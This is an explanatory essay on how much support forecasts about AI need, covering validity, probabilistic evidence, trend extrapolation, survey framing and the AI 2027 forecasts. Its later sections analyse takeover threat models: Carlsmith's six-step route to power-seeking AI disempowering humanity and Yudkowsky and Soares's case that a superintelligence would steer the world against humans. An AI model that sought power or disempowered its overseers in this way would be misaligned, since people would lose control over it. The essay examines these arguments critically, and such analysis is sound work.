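# How much support a conclusion about the future of AI needs

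## What it means for an AI outcome to follow

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) defend their conclusions by arguing from premises, by citing evidence that makes an outcome more or less probable, or by extending a measured trend. In all three cases they can say "it follows that", so the phrase may mean that an outcome is certain given some assumptions, that it is likely, or only that a trend, if extended, reaches a certain level in a certain year. A listener needs to know which is meant before deciding whether to agree.

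One claim from late 2026 is that AI will replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful version, forecasting that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo founded. People can defend the first claim on any of the three grounds, and it looks rather different on each.

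### Premises, evidence and trends

Suppose a debater argues that companies will replace the best human AI researchers as soon as AI systems can do every part of AI research better and more cheaply than those researchers. The debater adds that AI systems will reach that point before the end of 2027, and concludes that AI will replace the best human AI researchers by then.

These premises deductively imply the conclusion, which means the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are all true. An argument is valid if its premises imply its conclusion, and sound if its premises are also true. The debater's argument is valid, but it should persuade almost nobody, because the premise about 2027 already includes most of what a doubter doubts. The premise about companies is also questionable, since firms keep staff for many reasons besides output. The argument still helps the debater locate the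 disagreement, because anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and the debater can ask which one.

Patrick Maher begins *Confirmation Theory* (Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) by noting that observational evidence never logically implies a prediction about the future, because it covers only particular facts in the present and past. Every valid argument from today's AI systems to an outcome in 2027 therefore needs at least one premise that nobody has observed to be true, and that premise often goes unstated.

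Evidence can support a claim without implying it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in late 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That estimate implies nothing about 2027, but a reasonable person who learns of it should probably take the claim about AI researchers more seriously. This is called probabilistic support, a term with two senses that people often confuse. Evidence gives a claim incremental support when it raises the claim's probability, and absolute support when it makes that probability high. For example, someone who buys a second lottery ticket doubles their chance of winning but will still almost certainly lose.

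According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, hypotheses that a piece of evidence supports in the absolute sense must be consistent with one another, while hypotheses that it supports only incrementally need not be. For example, METR's estimate can raise both the probability that the milestone arrives in 2027 and the probability that it arrives in 2028, while lowering the probability that it arrives in the 2030s. Two forecasters who disagree about the year can then both say truthfully that the evidence supports them, which would be impossible if "supports" meant "makes probable".

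Evidence can shift an opinion by a little or a lot without anyone having to accept a premise outright. This is useful when thinking about the future of AI, where almost every premise is uncertain, but the reasoning stays fallible however much evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats a joke, attributed to the philosopher Morris Raphael Cohen, that logic textbooks endorse in their part on induction the same fallacies they expose in their part on deduction.

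The third ground is extrapolation, which means inferring values beyond the observed range by assuming that a measured pattern continues. It is attractive because it yields a date, but the date can depend on which measure is extended. Lifland and colleagues extended different measures of AI's contribution to research and got dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

An extrapolated pattern may not continue, and the quantity it measures may not have much to do with the milestone. Whether the pattern will continue is a case of the problem of induction, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* describes as the question of what to believe about the future when knowledge stops at the present. The link to the milestone is uncertain even for a popular measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working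 time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

It is easy to turn an extrapolation into a valid argument. For example, AI's time horizon has doubled every so many months; it will keep doing so through 2027; once it passes a certain length, AI can replace the best researchers; therefore AI can replace them by a certain date. Putting the extrapolation in this form makes the reasoning look stricter but adds no support. Doubts about the trend are now doubts about the premise that the doubling will continue, and doubts about the measure are now doubts about the premise that gives the required length. The argument also shows only that AI can replace these researchers, so it needs a further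 premise about what companies do to support the original claim that AI will replace them.

In practice, forecasters need all three grounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) states that no established method exists for making such judgments well, and concludes that people must combine several noisy methods. Expressing each method's result as a probability makes this possible.

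### Credence, prior, posterior and calibration

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. *Bayesian Epistemology*, another encyclopedia entry, gives the familiar example of a person who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will survive until his next conference presentation, and is less confident that the presentation will go well.

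Skillful Reasoning's *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* lists the basic rules for credences, including that credences in a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive possibilities add up to 1, and that nobody should believe "A and B" more strongly than A alone. It follows that if A implies B, a person's credence in B should be at least as high as their credence in A. Someone who gives 30% to AI replacing every researcher by 2028 has to give at least 30% to AI replacing the best researchers by then.

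The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the claim about AI researchers is 20%. The forecaster can picture this as 100 equally likely futures, with the claim coming true in 20 of them. An outside evaluator then reports that AI is speeding up research at a leading company. The forecaster judges that such a report would appear in 15 of the 20 futures where the claim comes true and in 20 of the 80 where it does not. Once the report is out, only those 35 futures remain possible. The claim comes true in 15 of them, so the posterior is 15/35, or about 43%.

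The report more than doubled the probability of the claim, which is strong incremental support, but the claim is still more likely false than true. A headline that called the report "evidence that AI will replace researchers by 2027" would be accurate in the incremental sense, but most readers would take it to mean that this will probably happen, which the forecaster does not believe.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether 43% was a good estimate. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 40% to each of a hundred claims, about forty of them come true. This test is hard to apply to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review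 of the field, points out that AI experts know the systems well but necessarily have no track record on AGI.

### Stating the claim

This arithmetic doesn't help if two people assign their numbers to different claims, so the first step is to write down exactly what the claim is. "AI will replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027" needs to be much more precise.

A claim's milestone is the level of AI capability or effect whose arrival it predicts. The word "replace" in a milestone could mean that companies dismiss their researchers or that they could do without them. The AI Futures Project means something close to the latter. Under its November 2026 definition, a Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, which can be true even if nobody loses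 a job. The group's earlier definition, in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* from 2025, was a system that matches the top human researcher at the work itself, finishes sooner, and is cheap enough for a company to run many copies at once. An AI with mediocre judgment and enormous speed might meet the 2026 definition, because its total output beats the human team's, but fail the 2025 one. A forecaster who compares the group's 2025 dates with its 2026 dates ought to check whether the change in definition accounts for some of the movement.

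Other speakers mean other milestones, some of which could be years apart. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noted in November 2026 that people use "timelines" for the time until a particular capability, until some effect in the physical world, until humans drop out of AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the course of events, until a visible AI takeover, or until everyone is dead.

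People also need a way to tell when a milestone has been reached. Outsiders cannot observe what a company would prefer in a hypothetical choice, so two people who want to settle a bet could agree on a stand-in. This could be a leading company's public statement that it has run its research for three months with no human choosing the experiments, or the verdict of a named evaluator with access to the company. Any stand-in will be imperfect and may come later than the milestone, but choosing one in advance is better than arguing in January 2028 about whether the milestone has been reached.

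Even the date in a forecast can be ambiguous. "By the end of 2027" is clear, but "by 2027" may mean before the year starts or before it ends, and "2027" alone is even less clear. When the AI Futures Project plotted the history of its members' forecasts, it had to treat a remark such as "2030" as the middle of 2030, because no record showed which part of the year the speaker had meant. That assumption could be off by up to half a year, which matters for a forecast only a year or two out.

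The conditions attached to a forecast can change its probability substantially. Lifland and colleagues make their 2027 forecast on the assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone 60% on that condition, thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance, and gives the milestone only 10% if one occurs. The overall probability is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 47.5%. The forecaster can therefore say without contradiction that the milestone will probably arrive if nobody slows down, but that overall it probably won't. If governments do impose a slowdown and the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, that would neither confirm nor refute the conditional forecast.

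Finally, claims differ in strength. "AI could replace the best researchers by the end of 2027" means only that this is a realistic possibility, so the speaker isn't refuted if it doesn't happen. "Probably will" means that the probability is above one half. "Must" means that the outcome cannot fail to happen, so an opponent can defeat the claim by describing a way it might fail that the speaker cannot rule out. Speakers shift between these strengths, typically defending "could" when challenged and returning to "will" afterwards. Sometimes a single sentence makes claims of two strengths, as when the AI Futures Project writes that AGI and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) "will eventually be built and might be built soon".

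A number is better than any of these words when the speaker can give one. Lifland and colleagues call a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 likely. Mowshowitz puts it under 50%, though "not so far under". Their estimates may be only ten points apart, even though one counts as likely and the other as unlikely.

With the gaps filled, the opening claim might read: "If no government or leading company deliberately slows frontier AI development, there is a 55% chance that by 31 December 2027 at least one leading AI company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the best human researchers without AI, as judged by an evaluator we have both accepted." The wording is awkward, but two people can disagree about this claim productively.

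### Every task and every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers show that forecasts can depend heavily on how the milestone is worded. In the October 2023 round of its survey, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 published researchers when they expect machines to outperform people. Some respondents were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another randomly chosen group was asked about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

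The journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), gives the year in which the pooled forecast reaches an even chance, for each of the three rounds that used both questions:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap is 69 years in the latest round and more than a century in the middle one, and it is in the wrong direction. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats humans at every task ought to beat them at every occupation. The rule about implication then requires at least as much credence in full automation by any given date as in high-level machine intelligence by that date. In the 2023 figures, the pooled forecast for high-level machine intelligence reaches 50% by 2047, while the forecast for full automation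 is 10% by 2037 and does not reach 50% until 2116.

This means that the pooled answers do not describe one consistent view of the future. It does not show that any individual researcher was inconsistent, since different people answered the two questions. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the cause, but the possible causes they list correspond closely to the parts of a claim. Respondents may have understood the milestone differently, perhaps counting physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a task. Only the question about tasks included the condition that human scientific activity continues without major disruption. Respondents may have read "full automation" as requiring adoption, despite the instructions. The order of questions may also have mattered. Those asked about full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers,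 then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and such concrete examples could well make anyone more cautious. Different understandings of the milestone and the order of questions seem the most plausible causes, but the survey cannot separate them.

Even the form of the date question changed the answers. The researchers asked half the respondents for the probability of a milestone by fixed years, and the other half for the years by which they would give it fixed probabilities. The first group put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away. A third method took respondents' estimates of how far their own field had already progressed towards human level and assumed a constant pace. It gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far from the 93 years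 from the question about occupations.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey team tested questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, found in early rounds that framing affected responses, and kept the variants to expose the effect. It is careless to write that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" without including the question, because an opponent can quote the same survey just as accurately and write "not until 2116".

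### A most likely year reported as a prediction

The other common failure is to read a claim as stronger than it was meant to be. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, so they tried to be as concrete as possible. Many readers mistook the story's detail for confidence about the date.

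In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the runaway improvement that automated AI research might set off) had already moved from 2027 to 2028, though he still considered 2027 the most likely year. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the writing began and had moved later by publication.

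The mode of a forecast is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the probability of arrival reaches 50%. The two differ whenever a forecast has a long tail of later dates, as forecasts of AI milestones nearly always do. A forecaster might give a milestone an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and spread the remaining 43% over later years and "never". The mode is 2027. The cumulative probability is only 28% at the end of 2027 and passes 50% during 2029, so the median is 2029. The forecaster can therefore say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that the milestone will probably not arrive by the end of 2027.

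In January 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo was pushing back his timeline, as in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Capacity, a trade publication, called 2027 the scenario's "central estimate", which most readers would take to mean the median. Judging by the Romanian summary in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the Guardian's story mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, but compared that year with new dates in the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence as though they were all the same kind of estimate.

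The AI Futures Project replied on 27 January in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead wrote that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. They objected that several outlets had compared their old mode with the new model's output at median settings, and had mistaken the default display on the model's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's opinion. They accepted some blame because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

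Their table of past forecasts allows a fair comparison. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, and a slip of two and a half to three and a half years within nine months deserves reporting. But the newspapers got the starting point wrong, and therefore the size of the change.

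The error outlasts the news story and affects how readers understand later forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the group settled on 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Readers who remember 2027 as a firm prediction that the group later withdrew will think the group has now gone back to it. The title of the November post, which ends "Will Happen in 2027 After All", reinforces that impression.

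### The steps after the claim

With the milestone, test of arrival, date, conditions and strength written down, a forecaster or debater can work through the rest in order:

1. Test any argument from premises, looking first for the unstated assumption about the future.
2. Choose a starting probability, which is awkward for an event that has never happened.
3. Weigh each new piece of evidence by how much more expected it is if the claim is true than if it is false.
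4. Extend the relevant trends, trying more than one curve.
5. Connect the trend to the milestone, since a score on a test is rarely the thing anyone cares about.
6. Check how well similar arguments, updates and extrapolations have done in the past.
7. Set the bar: decide how probable the claim has to be before believing it, asserting it in public or spending money on it.

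## Testing an argument from premises to a future outcome

The best-known argument from premises about the future of AI comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

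An argument is invalid if its premises could be true while its conclusion is false. Good's argument allows at least two such situations. The machine might be able to design a better successor but never do it, because its owners forbid it or its goals don't require it. Or each machine might design a better one, but with smaller and smaller improvements. If the first successor is 10% more capable than its designer, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the original, so there is no intelligence explosion.

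Good's argument is invalid as he stated it, but that isn't enough reason to reject it. Most invalid arguments that clever people find convincing are missing a premise, which a sympathetic reader can add and then ask whether it is true. Good's argument needs a premise that machines able to design better successors will do so, and another that the improvements don't shrink too fast.

Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, so long as the machine is docile enough to explain how to control it. People often leave out that condition when they quote him.

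### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out to repair the argument in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

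1. Before long, there will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. Soon after AI arrives, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. Soon after AI+ arrives, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore, before too long, there will be AI++.

Every line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It could be a nuclear war, a ban, or lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers could defend the argument in 2010 while saying that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

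This argument is valid. Chalmers formalised it so that opponents could see which premise they must deny and what the denial costs them.

Chalmers supports each premise with further arguments. For the equivalence premise, he points out that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. For the extension premise, he argues that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning qualifies because people can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Biological reproduction does not, he remarks, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not qualify either, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

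The amplification premise restates Good's idea as a series of systems, each of which creates a significantly more intelligent one. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designers, 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase. Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in this part of the argument.

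### When "intelligence" changes its meaning

An argument can look valid and still fail because a word means one thing in one premise and something else in the next. The test is to replace the word with the same definition wherever it appears, then check whether every premise is still plausible.

The strength of this argument depends on what "intelligence" means. If it means skill at designing AI systems, the amplification premise is fairly plausible, but the conclusion is only that there will be extraordinarily good designers of AI systems. If it means general cognitive ability, the conclusion is dramatic, but the amplification premise requires design skill to rise along with other cognitive abilities. Someone who uses the narrow meaning to defend the premise and the broad one to state the conclusion is equivocating.

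Chalmers saw that the meaning of "intelligence" could shift during the argument, so he restated the argument without the word. The new version requires a capacity G such that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about and that rises if G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. The link between G and H is now an explicit premise. Chalmers finds this premise more plausible when H is the ability to do science than when it is the ability to be happy, and he regards the strength of such correlations as an open question.

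A related problem is that there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. On a scale where every tenfold increase counts as one point, the hundredfold rise above is a gain of two points. He answers that the scale must match people's ordinary idea of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to be interesting. That's reasonable, but it means that phrases like "ten times smarter than a human" can't support an argument until the speaker explains what is being multiplied.

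### What "absent defeaters" leaves out

Chalmers's premises imply a conditional conclusion. A person could accept all three premises and still expect no superintelligence because they expect governments to prevent it. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to continue.

The unconditional probability can be much lower than the probability without defeaters, as with a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown. If superintelligence has an 80% chance without defeaters and practically no chance with them, and the chance of there being no defeaters is 60%, the overall probability is only 48%.

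Chalmers is right to limit what counts as a defeater. If anything that prevents superintelligence counted, the conclusion would be that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which is nearly trivial. But the limit is unclear, because Chalmers says that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. Suppose companies can't build chip factories quickly enough to keep improvement going. A defender can classify the shortage as a defeater and correctly say that the argument still holds, but its conclusion is then less informative, so opponents should ask for a list of defeaters in advance.

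### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumption

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the amplification premise. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

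Two of his five reasons are that the claim that such growth will happen is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent vastly more on it as the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold.

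His third reason is bottlenecks. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. His fourth is physical limits, such as energy and the size of atoms. His last reason is that performance tends to grow much more slowly than the inputs. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

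He then turns to Chalmers's evidence for proportionality, which is thin. Chalmers observed that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human led to a large difference in what they designed. Turing designed a computer, while the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. He also notes that the example relies on the shift in meaning described above, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

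This criticism of the Turing example seems right. The five reasons are harder to assess, because diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough. In the series at the start of this section, the improvement halved with each generation and the total gain stalled at 21%. If the improvement starts at 10% and shrinks by only 1% of its value each generation (10%, 9.9%, 9.8%...), intelligence still grows a hundredfold in 65 generations, compared with 49 if the improvement stays at 10%, and eventually levels off at about 17,000 times the starting point. Chalmers needs proportionality to hold approximately, for long enough. Examples from drug discovery and agriculture show that returns diminish in many fields, but not how fast returns would diminish in AI research.

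Thorstad challenged defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure of performance that had risen exponentially, and wrote that none had done so. METR's time horizon, published a year later, is at least a candidate, although the computing power used for the models it measures also grew exponentially.

The best reply concedes part of the objection. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Davidson and Kirk-Giannini (2025) separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The bottleneck example shows why this might be so. If bottlenecks limit the speedup to tenfold, research can't go a thousand times faster, but it could still make ten years of progress in one year. In the abstract of a talk titled *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the speaker similarly considers the most extreme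 scenarios highly improbable but defends the possibility of safety-relevant changes within a short time.

Davidson and Kirk-Giannini also defend strong growth, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate. Much depends on whether doubling the computing power for AIs doing research doubles the research they do. A commenter on their online draft objected that a thousand copies of one AI would share the same blind spots, whereas a thousand human researchers bring different ideas and training. Someone defending the paper replied that a company hiring a thousand humans has to accept weaker candidates as it goes, while every copy of an excellent researcher is excellent. Both points are plausible, but neither settles how much the copies would add. The same commenter corrected the draft's estimate of the returns to research in one field, linear programming.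 The corrected 90% interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42. In models of this kind, progress accelerates if the figure is above 1 and slows if it is below, so the estimate is consistent with either outcome.

Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats the amplification premise as obvious. It doesn't show that the premise is false, and it is much weaker against a version that requires only a burst of rapid progress.

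### Predicting the endpoint without the path

Some people argue for a future outcome without defending any particular sequence of steps. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone. They argue that this outcome is easier to predict than how it would happen, which they do not claim to know.

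Their main analogy is chess. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to the book, they write that a person playing against the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. The book also gives the example of an ice cube in hot water, which will melt although nobody can say where each molecule will go. Yudkowsky made the same point years earlier in *Belief in Intelligence*, using the example of a friend driving him to the airport. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns his friend will take, but he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car.

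These analogies do show that endpoints are sometimes more predictable than paths. Similarly, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Such predictions are possible because nearly every path leads to the same outcome. Suppose there are twenty equally likely paths. If the outcome has a 95% chance on each of them, its overall probability is 95%, even though each path is improbable. If it has a 95% chance on ten of the paths and no chance on the others, its overall probability is 47.5%. The forecaster needs some reason to think that the paths converge, but doesn't need to know which one the world will take.

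For the ice cube, physics supplies the reason. For Stockfish and the driver, it is knowledge of a goal. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* noted that to predict a win by the chess champion Garry Kasparov, it isn't enough to have probabilities for each of his moves, because one also has to know that he is trying to win. With superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can predict the goal in any detail. Their conclusion therefore needs something like these premises:

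1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. It consistently steers the world towards some outcome.
3. It is so much better at steering than anyone who opposes it that it gets that outcome.
4. Almost every outcome it might steer towards leaves no humans alive.

The conclusion follows from the premises if it keeps the word "almost". The chess analogy supports the third premise but is irrelevant to the fourth. Its support for the third is limited because chess has two players, fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, and one side's gain is always the other's loss. Even in chess, greater skill doesn't guarantee a win, since Stockfish would lose to a strong human if it had to start without its queen and rooks. The analogy can't show whether a superintelligence would start from a strong or a weak position, which depends on factories, security and how many other AIs there are.

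Reviewers have focused on the premises about goals. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for neither stating their premises clearly nor offering a theory that data could refute. It objects in particular to their support for the claim that trained AIs would have alien preferences, which comes largely from an analogy with evolution. According to the analogy, nobody can predict what a trained AI will want, just as nobody could have predicted that natural selection would produce humans who like ice cream. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also treats the matter as open.

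The complaint about falsifiability is partly fair. A theory about an endpoint doesn't have to predict everything on the way, but it usually predicts something. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. Anyone who claims to know where AI is heading should be able to name some observation, made before the outcome, that would lower their confidence.

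### How doubt adds up

The premises of a forecast are usually only probable, so even a valid argument from them does not make the conclusion certain. A theorem by the philosopher Ernest Adams limits how improbable the conclusion can be. The improbability of a claim is 1 minus its probability, and the theorem states that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of its premises.

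If the argument is valid, the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false. So the probability that the conclusion is false can't exceed that sum either.

If a valid argument has four premises, each 90% probable, its conclusion is at least 60% probable, because the premises' chances of being false add up to 40%. No higher probability is guaranteed. Among 100 equally likely futures, for example, each premise could be false in a different ten, leaving 60 in which all four are true. If the conclusion is false in the other 40, its probability is exactly 60%.

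That is the worst case. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of some has no effect on the probability of the rest, all four hold with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65.6%. If they tend to fail together, the probability is higher, up to 90% if all four fail in the same ten futures. The conclusion can be more probable than the four premises together, because it may be true for a reason unrelated to the argument.

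The guarantee weakens quickly as premises are added. With ten premises at 90% each, the improbabilities add up to 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A debater who gets an opponent to agree that each of ten premises is "very likely" has therefore not yet shown that the conclusion is likely, even though the argument is valid.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made an argument of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

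| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI agents that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
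| Some deployed agents do seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each number is conditional on the earlier steps, so their product is the probability that all six happen, and Carlsmith doesn't have to assume the steps are independent. But each estimate requires some imagination. For the fifth step, he had to picture a world in which misaligned AI had already done enormous damage, and ask whether people would regain control.

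The product is sensitive to modest changes in the estimates. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points takes it from 5% to 12%, and lowering them by the same amount takes it to just under 2%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small shifts over several steps are enough to double the risk, so a doubling need not reflect a major change of mind.

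The 5% is the probability of catastrophe by the route Carlsmith describes, so it leaves out catastrophes that AI might cause in other ways. Other routes might include a person using AI to design a weapon, or power-seeking by systems that don't fit Carlsmith's description. If AI has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in the futures where at least one of the six steps fails, those futures add 3.8 percentage points, for a total of about 9%. The product of the steps' probabilities is a minimum for the outcome's probability if the steps together guarantee the outcome, and a maximum only if every step is necessary. Anyone who uses a low product to argue that something won't happen therefore has to show that it can't happen unless every step holds.

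### Too many stages, and too few

Yudkowsky thinks that calculations like Carlsmith's tend to give probabilities that are too low, and he calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. A person lists many stages leading to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities, and gets a tiny number. The same method would give a tiny number for many things that have happened. In his example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver noted that a 50% chance at each stage would give Trump about a 2% chance overall. Trump went on to win the nomination.

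People who estimate the chance of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of its stages make three common mistakes. They are reluctant to give a stage 98% even when they should, so each added stage lowers the product too far. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. Probably most important, they fail to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages having happened. Suppose a candidate must survive six stages of a race. There is a 20% chance that he is strong, with a 95% chance of surviving each stage, and an 80% chance that he is weak, with a 40% chance at each. Before the race starts, his chance of surviving any given stage is 51%, and using that figure for all six stages gives a 1.8% chance of surviving them all. But if he survives the first three, the chance that he is strong rises from 20% to about 77%, and he will probably survive the next three. The correct chance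 of surviving all six is about 15%.

Soares raised the fallacy in his 2021 review of Carlsmith's report. He worked from a shorter, three-step version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix: people can build such systems, safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these steps probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that even this was too low, because of the fallacy and because he thought there were other routes to catastrophe.

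The comparison does not support the idea that Carlsmith's total was low because he used too many stages, since his own product was still about 5% with half as many. The two men disagreed mainly about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether humanity could recover from failure, and those disagreements remain however the argument is divided. Still, the fallacy is common enough to check for. One way is to merge some stages, estimate again, and see whether the product changes. Another is to estimate the probability of the opposite outcome by the same method, which Soares in effect recommends when he argues that survival also requires many things to go right. If someone lists five requirements for avoiding catastrophe and gives each an 80% probability, the probability of survival is about 33%. The probabilities of survival and catastrophe should add up to 100%, but 33% and 5% add up to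 only 38%, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

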